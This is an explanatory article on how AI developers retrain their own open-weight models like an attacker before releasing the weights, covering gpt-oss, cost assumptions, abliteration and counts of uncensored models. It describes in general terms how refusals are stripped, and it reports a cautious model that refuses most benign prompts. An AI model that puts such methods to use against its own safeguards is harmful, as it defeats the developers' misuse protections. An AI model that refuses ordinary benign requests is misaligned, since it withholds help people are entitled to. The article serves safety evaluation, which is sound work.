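# Adversarial fine-tuning evaluations before the release of model weights

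## Why developers attack their own models before releasing the weights

An adversarial fine-tuning evaluation is a safety test in which an AI developer retrains its own model as a malicious user might, then measures what the retrained model can do. Developers run the test before they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because afterward anyone with suitable hardware can do the same retraining and the developer cannot stop them. In August 2025 OpenAI released two language models under the name gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company had first tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology and hacking, using a technique the paper calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

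### Weights, and two ways of changing them

A language model is a very long calculation that turns a text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. A finished model's knowledge and abilities are stored in these numbers. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion of them, which take up about 61 gibibytes according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). That is small enough to fit on a laptop's disk and to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. Training the model took 2.1 million hours of computing time on Nvidia's H100 chips, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result for free.

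An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Withholding these does little to hinder retraining, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model without them.

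Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts x with desired answers y, and the model learns to imitate those answers as training adjusts its weights to raise log p(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each desired answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own answers, a grader (a program, a person or another model) gives each one a score r(x, y), and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score.

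Supervised fine-tuning requires a person or a stronger model that can do the task well enough to demonstrate it, while RL requires only a way to tell good attempts from bad ones and a model that sometimes succeeds. Capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string of text, can be graded almost automatically by checking the string. It is much harder to judge whether a laboratory procedure would work without carrying it out.

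Developers use the same tools for refusal training, in which a model that would answer almost anything learns to decline harmful requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way with deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but can leave the underlying knowledge in place. Many studies have found that further training can cheaply reverse the change in behaviour.

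### What a developer gives up on release

Refusals are only one of the protections around a model that a developer keeps on its own servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for a current hosted model. One layer is the model's own resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals), and another is classifiers, separate programs that screen for harmful use. The model also refuses more broadly when OpenAI has flagged a user as potentially high risk, and the company continues to monitor for problems and adjust the safeguards after launch.

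OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sorts protections against malicious users under three claims the company might make: that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model (robustness), that OpenAI would catch them before the harm grew too large (usage monitoring), or that the people with access will not misuse the model (trust-based access). Publishing the weights without restrictions rules out monitoring and trust-based access, since anyone can then run the model on their own machine. Robustness remains only in a weak sense. The published model still refuses harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away without needing a clever prompt.

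Releasing the weights also removes the filters, because they are separate software that a downloader has no reason to install. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer trace misuse to its source, limit how much one user asks, or close an account. The developer also can't fix a flaw for every user at once, as a company that hosts a model can, because a corrected version of an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to adopt it.

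The developer also cannot take a model back after releasing its weights, though it can release a closed model at any time, and Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" for this reason. Altered copies cannot be recalled either. One skilled team can remove the refusals and post the result, and people who could never have done the training themselves can download it. The difficulty of fine-tuning therefore limits how many people make a dangerous version, but it is a poor guide to how many end up using one.

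The contrast with hosted models is not clear-cut. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to override safety training, although the company can still shut the service off. Filtering the training data also continues to protect a model after release, until somebody trains it on the missing material. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering among the most durable defences available, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that safety training is the only mitigation that still works after release.

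Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so developers have to test the model first. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of a model already in use. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only after it had completed the safety evaluations.

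### What a refusal rate leaves out

Reports on open models have often measured safety by the refusal rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model declines. Wallace and colleagues criticised this practice in 2025, citing the 2024 reports on Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3. They granted that refusal tests provide some useful signal but saw "one key flaw": the tests evaluate the model as released, and a determined attacker will modify it.

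Suppose two models each refuse 99 out of 100 requests for help with a pathogen. One has learned enough virology to guide a beginner, while the other would get the steps wrong. If someone trains both to comply, only the first becomes dangerous, and a reader could not have identified it from the published refusal rates.

In OpenAI's own tests, the safety-trained gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, because it refused to answer. Human experts score roughly 20% on the same questions, and the model scored higher than the experts after OpenAI retrained it. The original score reflected the model's refusals, and treating it as a measure of ability would have been a serious mistake.

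Refusal rates are still useful for predicting how a model will respond to the many users who never modify its weights. Even for these users, a measured rate can become outdated, because developers often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened refusals. To assess severe misuse, they would instead measure the ability that a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning.

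### Two kinds of attack

An outsider can attempt that extraction in two ways, and Wallace and colleagues simulated both. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with requests that it would otherwise decline. Testing the resulting helpful-only variant reveals abilities that the refusals had hidden. Capability training aims to make the model better at the dangerous subject itself, through practice on relevant problems, specialist data, or training to use tools such as a web browser more effectively. This can happen without bad intent, because someone who trains a model to be better at general science or at defending computers may also raise its dangerous abilities.

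Removing a model's refusals takes no knowledge of biology, but training it to be better at biology may require a biologist to assemble good data. A developer that tests only a helpful-only variant learns what could happen if someone only removes the refusals, but much less about what a well-funded group could do by also training the model for its purpose.

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's general policy, calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, including when the model will only be hosted. It names fine-tuning as an extra measure when OpenAI will release the weights. Researchers call both methods elicitation, the effort to bring out the most that a model can do. Elicitation also includes letting the model try a task many times and adding software that helps it plan and use tools.

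Strictly speaking, a simulated attack can establish only a lower bound on what people could extract from a model. If the attack lifts the model to some score, the weights allow at least that score, and if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless write of estimating the worst case, and Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds. OpenAI accepts the limit in its framework, which treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. How far the true maximum lies above the measured one depends on how hard the developer tried.

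### How much ability is too much

Developers can't use a test score to make a decision until somebody has said what score would be alarming. They do this in safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a company names the dangers it tracks, sets capability thresholds for them, and commits to strengthening safeguards or withholding a model if it reaches a threshold. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research, each with a "High" threshold and a higher "Critical" one.

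Under OpenAI's definition, a model has High biological capability if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the novice could have got with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify.

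Nobody can run the direct test, which would mean watching novices try to build weapons. OpenAI instead sets "indicative thresholds" on substitute tests. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI can also act without definitive evidence that a model could meaningfully help a novice, as it did when it launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, in July 2025. It treated the agent as High in biology and switched on the associated safeguards.

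That precaution is mostly unavailable for an open-weight model. If a model has High capability, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before deploying it outside the company, and publishing the weights removes most of the safeguards it lists. A finding of High capability would nearly amount to a decision to keep the weights private, although OpenAI does not put it in those words.

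OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The biological definition also appears, almost word for word, as the second of three risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European rules.

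### From the assumed attacker to the release decision

In an evaluation, the developer assumes an attacker with a certain amount of skill, data, computing power and time. The developer modifies the model as that attacker would and tests what the modified model can do. It then compares the results with a threshold or with other models to decide whether to release the weights.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and plenty of computing power who could not have built such a model from scratch. OpenAI retrained the larger gpt-oss model, mainly by reinforcement learning, to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology and hacking. It then tested the retrained model with exams and exercises in both fields. It compared the results with those of its closed model o3 and, in biology, with those of human experts and other companies' open-weight models. OpenAI's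 Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High capability level in either field, and OpenAI published the weights.

If the developer underestimates attackers, it will build a weaker model than real attackers could, and every later score will be too low, however good the tests are. The same scores can also support different conclusions depending on what they are compared with. A model may fall below a fixed threshold and still be the most dangerous one that anyone can download. Wallace and colleagues therefore presented their results as one input to the decision on gpt-oss, alongside threat models and the available safeguards, and left the final judgment of risk to OpenAI's wider review.

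## The attacker assumed: skill, compute and data

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows machine learning, has access to strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, and can collect specialist data on the harmful subject. The attacker can also pay for a lot of computing, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours" (a GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). But the attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

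### Whom the assumptions include

Someone with the assumed expertise can set up a training run on a model as large as gpt-oss, notice when it is going wrong, and fix it. This takes experience because, during reinforcement learning, a model can score higher with the grader without getting better at the task, or lose some of its general ability while it learns to comply with harmful requests. The assumption excludes people who can only run a model that somebody else has prepared.

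Reinforcement learning infrastructure is the software and hardware that run many copies of a model on tasks at once, grade the attempts and adjust the weights. An attacker who has it can train a model on long tasks that involve searching the web or typing commands into a computer. A group that can only do supervised fine-tuning would first need demonstrations of such tasks.

The assumption about data is the vaguest, since collecting specialist data could mean anything from downloading public exam questions to hiring a virologist. For the biology training, Wallace and colleagues combined public datasets with OpenAI's internal ones and with artificial examples. They note in a footnote that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has. However, their hacking data contained no real-world zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about), which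 a real group might have.

Evaluators assume that the attacker can't build a model comparable to the one being released, which excludes the leading AI companies and any government that could build one. These groups would gain little from downloading the weights, so excluding them makes sense if the aim is to measure how much danger the release adds.

The assumption that an attacker cannot build a whole model is less convincing as a reason to limit the method of attack. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A group that could not build the whole model might still be able to resume pretraining on a modest collection of the missing documents. Wallace and colleagues list this among the things that might have raised their scores further, but their own attack used only post-training,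 the training that follows pretraining.

### OpenAI's tools in the attacker's hands

Wallace and colleagues simulated the attack with the training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Few real attackers would have a system as good. According to OpenAI's model card, the team also consulted OpenAI's internal researchers about the best settings for the training runs.

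The simulated attacker had other advantages. The biology training included browsing data that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web-research product, and practice problems written partly with the closed model o3. The hacking training used worked solutions from an unreleased predecessor of o3. An outsider could pay to use o3 but had no access to the predecessor or to OpenAI's private data.

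A failed attack is more informative when the attacker has good tools. If amateurs had failed to make gpt-oss much better at biology, the most likely explanation would have been their own mistakes. That explanation is much weaker when OpenAI's staff do the training with OpenAI's system.

That reasoning has limits. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the test, and Wallace and colleagues did not expect more of it to change the model's general abilities dramatically. An attacker using a different method might find gains that OpenAI's method had missed. For hacking, the researchers briefly tried supervised fine-tuning and more elaborate scaffolding (software around a model that helps it plan and use tools), but neither helped much. Their training system was first-rate, but they acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small and their tools basic.

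Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because OpenAI keeps the training system private. The paper describes the procedure only in general terms to avoid instructing real attackers.

### What seven figures buys

"Seven figures" covers everything from $1 million to just under $10 million. Dividing such a budget by a chip's hourly rental price gives the number of GPU-hours it buys. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on Nvidia's H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed H100 rentals from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 2026. The median advertised price that week was $3.53. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

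At the price of completed rentals, the smallest seven-figure budget compares as follows with the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI's model card gives for the original run:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2.74 ≈ 365,000 H100-hours

365,000 ÷ 2,100,000 ≈ 17% of the original run

| Price per H100-hour | $1 million buys | Share of original run | $5 million buys | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | 365,000 hours | 17% | 1,825,000 hours | 87% |
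| $3.53 (advertised median) | 283,000 hours | 13% | 1,416,000 hours | 67% |
| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved) | 168,000 hours | 8% | 838,000 hours | 40% |

Even the smallest of these amounts is a lot of compute for fine-tuning a model that someone else has trained. Removing refusals takes far less, so a budget in the millions matters mainly for capability training.

The threat model starts to look odd at the upper end, where a seven-figure budget could cover the whole training run. At $2.74 an hour, 2.1 million H100-hours cost about $5.8 million. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-market research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the H100 at $2.90 an hour in August 2025, when OpenAI released the model. An attacker with $7 million could have repeated the run then for about $6.1 million, though at Amazon's current price it would cost about $12.5 million.

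The assumption that the attacker can't build such a model must therefore rest mostly on a lack of expertise, and on costs that the 2.1 million hours leave out. Anyone starting from scratch must also gather trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of training text and pay for the experiments that fail before the final run. The model card gives the figure in its pretraining section, so the figure may also exclude the reinforcement learning that followed.

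The percentages can also make the attacker look stronger than they are, because doubling the GPU-hours does not double the supply of good practice problems. Wallace and colleagues trained their hacking model on 264 challenges, and with twice the compute it would have spent much of the extra time repeating them. Money can buy some data, since a strong model can write practice problems, as o3 did for biology. It can also pay for experts, but a group planning a biological attack has to find virologists who are willing to help and will keep quiet.

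The seven-figure budget is what Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker could spend, not a report of what OpenAI spent. Their chart of the biology model's progress counts training steps, which readers can't convert into GPU-hours without knowing how much compute each step used.

### Four classes of attacker

Tse and colleagues distinguish at least four classes of people who might make use of an open-weight model's dangerous abilities:

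- Ordinary users leave the weights as they are and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available software for fine-tuning and editing models. This includes LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
- Professional teams have the engineers to fine-tune the full model, build agents with it and optimise the system around it.
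- Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, data of their own, and money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

OpenAI's attacker falls between the professional teams and the well-resourced actors. The framework defines a professional team as having engineering capacity but no particular wealth or private data, whereas OpenAI's attacker has millions of dollars and can collect specialist material. But an actor with a developer's resources could presumably build a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI's attacker can't. The simulation came closer to the well-resourced actors than the written description did, because it used a real developer's training system and private data.

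This placement is rough because Tse and colleagues give no dollar amounts or GPU-hours for their classes. It still matters because they want developers to assume a well-resourced actor, and the attacker OpenAI described is somewhat weaker.

Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between the classes more important than any one of them, because ordinary users can download models that a more capable team has modified. Wallace and colleagues cite several already public "uncensored" versions of open models, including a DeepSeek-R1 retrained by the AI search company Perplexity.

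Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 teams are able to make a modified version of some model, and that each independently has a 2% chance of making and publishing one. The chance that at least one team does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Everyone can therefore probably get a modified model, even though nearly all of the teams have done nothing. A developer that tests only what a typical downloader could do would miss this risk.

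The arithmetic probably applies better to removing refusals than to training capabilities. Many people want a model that never refuses, and some of them share their versions for free. A group that has spent millions of dollars training a model to help with biological weapons has good reason to keep it private. Still, a laboratory that trained a model for ordinary virology might publish the weights to help others in its field.

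OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, while its test assumes an attacker who is a machine-learning expert with a large budget. These are compatible because an expert can train the modified model and novices can then download and use it.

The novice still needs hardware to run the model. This is a small obstacle for gpt-oss, which can run on a single H100 that rents for about $3 an hour. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect them to be dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors. That expectation would be wrong if someone ran a modified copy as a service for others.

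### The parts of a budget

A full account of an attacker's budget would include not only compute but also training examples, experts' working time, the tools available to the model when it runs, the number of attempts at each task, and calendar time.

In a threat model, GPU-hours are a better measure of the attacker's compute than dollars, because the same budget buys different amounts of compute as prices change. SemiAnalysis puts the H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, when $1 million would have paid for about 151,000 hours. By August 2025, the same sum would have paid for about 345,000 hours.

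The number of examples means little unless the developer also explains how it used them. In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt the same task many times, so 264 hacking challenges can support much more training than 264 written answers would in supervised fine-tuning.

Experts' time is harder to measure, but one of OpenAI's biology tests gives some idea of it. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They submitted more than 100, and 52 passed quality checks. The procedures were for testing rather than training, but an attacker who wanted original training data of similar quality would need similar experts.

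Tools change what a given set of weights can do. A model with a web browser can look up facts it never learned, and a model with a terminal can run a program and see whether it works. Two scores are hard to compare if only one of the models had these tools.

Attempts can change a score even more. On hacking challenges, OpenAI ran the model 16 times per challenge and reported "pass@12", an estimate of how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. If a model solves a task with probability q on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

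pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 5% and k at 12, this comes to about 46%. The same model could therefore be reported as scoring 5% or 46% on the same task. Which figure better reflects the real danger depends on whether the attacker can keep trying after failing. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced group could retry hundreds of times while searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

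Calendar time determines how many chips the attacker needs at once. Using 365,000 GPU-hours in 30 days takes about 500 H100s running continuously, and spending the $5 million budget in the same time would take about 2,500. A skilled developer with one eight-chip server would need more than five years to use the 365,000 GPU-hours. Even an attacker with the money may have to wait for chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand rental capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026. Over a longer period, though, the attacker has the advantage. OpenAI had to finish its tests before the release, while someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can still retrain it with newer methods and data.

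Readers cannot check a report's conclusion if it gives only the compute used or only the data. Suppose one developer reports that it spent $5 million on GPU-hours and its model barely improved. The model may have reached its limit, or the developer may have run out of useful examples after the first $200,000. If a second developer reports only that it used 10,000 examples written by experts, readers cannot tell whether it trained for long enough to benefit from them. Another laboratory could not repeat either experiment or work out which developer had simulated the stronger attacker.

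Wallace and colleagues name their biology datasets, give the number of hacking challenges and describe the tools, but their threat model does not quantify the attacker's data or working time, and its compute figure is an example range whose upper end is ten times its lower end. When outside reviewers asked for clearer assumptions about attackers with few resources, OpenAI added language on these attackers' compute, skill and access to data, but deferred estimates of future costs.

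## Removing the refusals: who assumes the safeguards will be stripped

A refused question scores zero whether or not the model knows the answer, so evaluators who want to measure an open-weight model's ability remove its refusals first. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on questions about biological weapons from OpenAI's Gryphon Free Response test. A language model marks each answer against a detailed rubric, and a refusal contains nothing to mark. Other companies' models refused these questions too, so Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers.

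Refusals matter much less on other tests. The released model refused often on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, Gryphon, because most of the others use harmless questions about laboratory work as stand-ins for dangerous ones. gpt-oss never refused on the hacking exercises. An evaluator can avoid most refusals by asking only harmless questions, but must then assume that skill at ordinary laboratory work predicts skill at making a weapon.

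A very cautious model may refuse harmless questions as well. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS. On a set of difficult but mostly benign prompts, the smaller model refused 3.6% after its first round of fine-tuning and 81.5% by the time of release. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so the rise is more informative than the final figure. A model trained to be this cautious could score lower on a harmless biology exam because it refuses to answer some of the questions.

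### Separating willingness from knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the two things separately. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They first recorded the share of harmful requests that a model answers, c, and then its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, a. The product of the two is their estimate of the dangerous ability that a user can actually get at, and the "safety gap" is the difference that removing the safeguards makes:

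gap = (c × a) after removal − (c × a) before removal

In a hypothetical example, removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in two models without changing their knowledge. The small model answers 30% of the exam questions correctly and the large one 80%.

Small model: 0.90 × 0.30 − 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.24

Large model: 0.90 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.64

Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusals held back far more in large models than in small ones. In Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap between versions with and without refusals widened as the models grew. A developer that tests only the guarded version would therefore misjudge its largest model the most.

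The product of compliance and exam accuracy is a rough measure, and Dombrowski and colleagues call it limited. The requests used to measure compliance are openly harmful, while the exam questions are mostly benign, so the two scores come from different tasks. A model that complies with everything and guesses at random among four options would still score 0.25. The researchers settled for this measure because they knew of no public test that pairs realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

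### Uncensored models in circulation

Many people strip the safeguards from models, so testing a stripped model is not excessive caution. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. An abliterated model has had its weights edited to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal.

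10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a higher count for an earlier period. The company found 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to the site between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. The totals differ partly because Stokel-Walker's figure is based on labels, whereas 10a Labs also searched in Chinese and Japanese, checked the accounts of prolific uploaders and used a language model to sort the results. 10a Labs also counted uploads, so the same weights can appear several times.

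Until November 2025, people uploaded about 89 original uncensored models a month. Then a free tool automated most of the work, and the rate over the next four and a half months was about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

Taking such models down has had little effect on the supply. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but in November the same creator was still offering another version of GLM-5.3 on the site with its refusals removed. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, often under other accounts and on other sites, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place.

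Most of this activity may be harmless. 10a Labs also classified 411 of 1,643 published applications built on uncensored models, a quarter, as explicitly malicious. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Many of the uploaded models are also small, with 41% having between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. The counts show that stripped models are easy to find, but do not measure how much harm anyone has done with them or how capable the models remain.

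Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed that last point in *TamperBench*, which appeared at the KDD data-mining conference. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and method. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. A grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness.

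Each of the 21 models had at least one successful attack that raised its score above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had altered to resist tampering. These models are small, with around 8 billion parameters or fewer, but there is also evidence for larger ones. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and found that, without its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

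### Three developers that test a stripped model

Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents in July 2025 and found no sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published its gpt-oss experiment the next month, and at least two other developers have since reported tests on stripped models. These developers have disclosed very different amounts of detail about their tests.

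**OpenAI** gives the fullest of the three accounts. It added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues report that the model's refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0% and that, with mild changes to the training settings, it kept its general ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then ran this helpful-only variant through the biology and hacking tests and published its scores beside those of the released model.

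Wallace and colleagues do not say how many prompts they used, how much compute the stage took, or how refusals varied by subject. A refusal rate "near 0%" across all unsafe prompts could hide a higher rate on the small group about biological weapons. The high Gryphon score after training suggests that few refusals remained in that group, but a breakdown by subject would have settled the question. OpenAI sensibly kept the stripped weights private, but this means outsiders cannot check the results.

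OpenAI used the same approach to make its comparisons fairer. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of its closed model o3. For hacking, it used the ordinary o3, because that model refused only 0.7% of the time. It did not retrain the other companies' open-weight models.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling (975 billion parameters) on July 15, 2026, and Inkling-Small (276 billion) on July 30. The company states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight model. It therefore fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) tests on them. It found that the variants gave no new uplift, meaning extra help for someone attempting harm, and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company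 used this finding in its argument that release would add little risk.

Readers cannot verify that result because Thinking Machines did not publish the training data, the compute used, the stripped variants' scores, or a refusal rate to confirm that the stripping had worked. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the variants only as "refusal-suppressed" and meant to estimate latent capability. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats the description and the conclusion.

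Both cards give safety scores for the released models. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether models decline harmful requests, Inkling scored 98.6% and Inkling-Small 98.4%. On the adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS, they scored 78.0% and 71.6%. So the company published precise figures for a safeguard it considers removable, but only a verbal summary of what the models can do without it.

Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested it for CBRN and hacking ability, and is well placed to do so because it built the toolkit described above. But the company does not say whether FAR.AI received the stripped variants or only the guarded model. If FAR.AI had only the guarded model, its test is weaker support for the claim about latent ability.

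The Apertus project published its report on two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in October 2026. Xu and colleagues assume that anyone can remove the refusals, and describe the models' limited ability as the main defence against malicious use. The released 8-billion-parameter model already gives some support to that assumption, since it complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but with 31.5% of those wrapped in human-written jailbreaks.

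The team made abliterated versions of every release candidate, with the refusals removed, tested them alongside the versions with safeguards intact, and gave outside evaluators access to them. A bad enough result could block the release. Testers worked by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. On questions about indiscriminate weapons, they judged whether an answer was useful at all, and then whether it offered more than a brief web search would.

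Xu and colleagues imagined a moderately sophisticated person trying to build a weapon at home. They therefore excluded biological weapons, because these require specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons, because the parts are so hard to obtain. They accept that frontier models need tests for both but do not consider them a priority for models of this size. As a result, their in-house test barely overlaps with OpenAI's, which concentrated on biology.

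The abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none that the testers examined contained enough information to make the weapon at home or added to what is on the web. On requests related to sexual abuse, these models complied no more fully than other stripped models of the same size that anyone can already download.

Three outside bodies took part. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute, examined weapons capability; the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk; and the security company Orange Cyberdefense tested hacking. Orange Cyberdefense found the model of limited use for attacks, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. Xu and colleagues describe these results without giving scores or the number of test cases. They withhold the criteria for judging answers because these could help malicious users, but they will supply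 the full review on request.

| | gpt-oss | Inkling and Inkling-Small | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How refusals were removed | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, type not given | Editing the weights |
| Training data and compute | Not given | Not given | Abliteration needs no training |
| Refusals left afterwards | "Near 0%", no breakdown | Not given | Not given |
| Dangerous-capability results | Scores published | Verbal conclusion | Verbal findings, full review on request |
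| Outside testers given the stripped model | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

### Why a stripped model may still score low

Removing refusals adds no new ability, so this step could reveal almost nothing about hacking, where gpt-oss never refused. In biology, however, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to removing refusals and using a web browser.

The Apertus hacking result shows what a helpful-only test can miss. Orange Cyberdefense rated the models poorly partly because they did not reliably keep to the strict output formats that automated attacks depend on. Ordinary training improves formatting. In the Apertus team's records, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on a test of correctly formatted software commands after its first round of fine-tuning and 56.0% by release. An attacker could continue that training, so the finding describes the released models with their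 refusals removed and is a much weaker guide to what a skilled group could make of them.

A test can also fail because the evaluator damaged the model while stripping its refusals. When Hossain and colleagues stopped requiring models to keep most of their general ability, some models looked very harmful by the compliance score but had lost much of the competence that would make them useful to an attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues found that editing the weights preserved the quality of a model's answers to benign questions better than fine-tuning did.

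This leaves some doubt over the Apertus recipes. Xu and colleagues blame the missing information on "concept collapse". The result is reassuring if the original models had that weakness, but if the edits caused or worsened it, someone who removed the refusals more carefully might get better recipes. General test scores for the abliterated models would help show which explanation is right, but the account of the weapons tests includes none. OpenAI ran this check with GPQA, while Thinking Machines has not reported one.

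Refusals can also survive the attempt to remove them. The creator of the stripped version of GLM-5.3 that was still on Hugging Face in November claimed that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's stripped version refused none in Anthropic's tests. The two used different requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some people strip a model more thoroughly than others. An evaluator who removed the refusals incompletely would underestimate what a more careful attacker could get from the model.

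The size of that error is easy to calculate if the report gives the refusal rate. Suppose a stripped model scores 40% on a test while refusing half the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted is

0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 80%

If the model had refused nothing, the same 40% would mean that it got most of the answers wrong. The correction assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the others, which may be false, since a model is most likely to keep refusing the most dangerous questions. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided the problem on multiple-choice exams by recording which of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, even when it would have refused to reply. This method doesn't work for long written answers, where the evaluator has to count refusals and read what remains.

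Compliance scores can also overstate what a model can do. A grader that rewards specific and convincing answers may give high marks to a recipe that would never work, and the abliterated Apertus models wrote such recipes. Telling a plausible answer from a correct one takes a subject expert or a tested answer key. A developer that reports only how often its stripped model complied has not measured what the model can do.

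## Training for biological capability: the gpt-oss experiment

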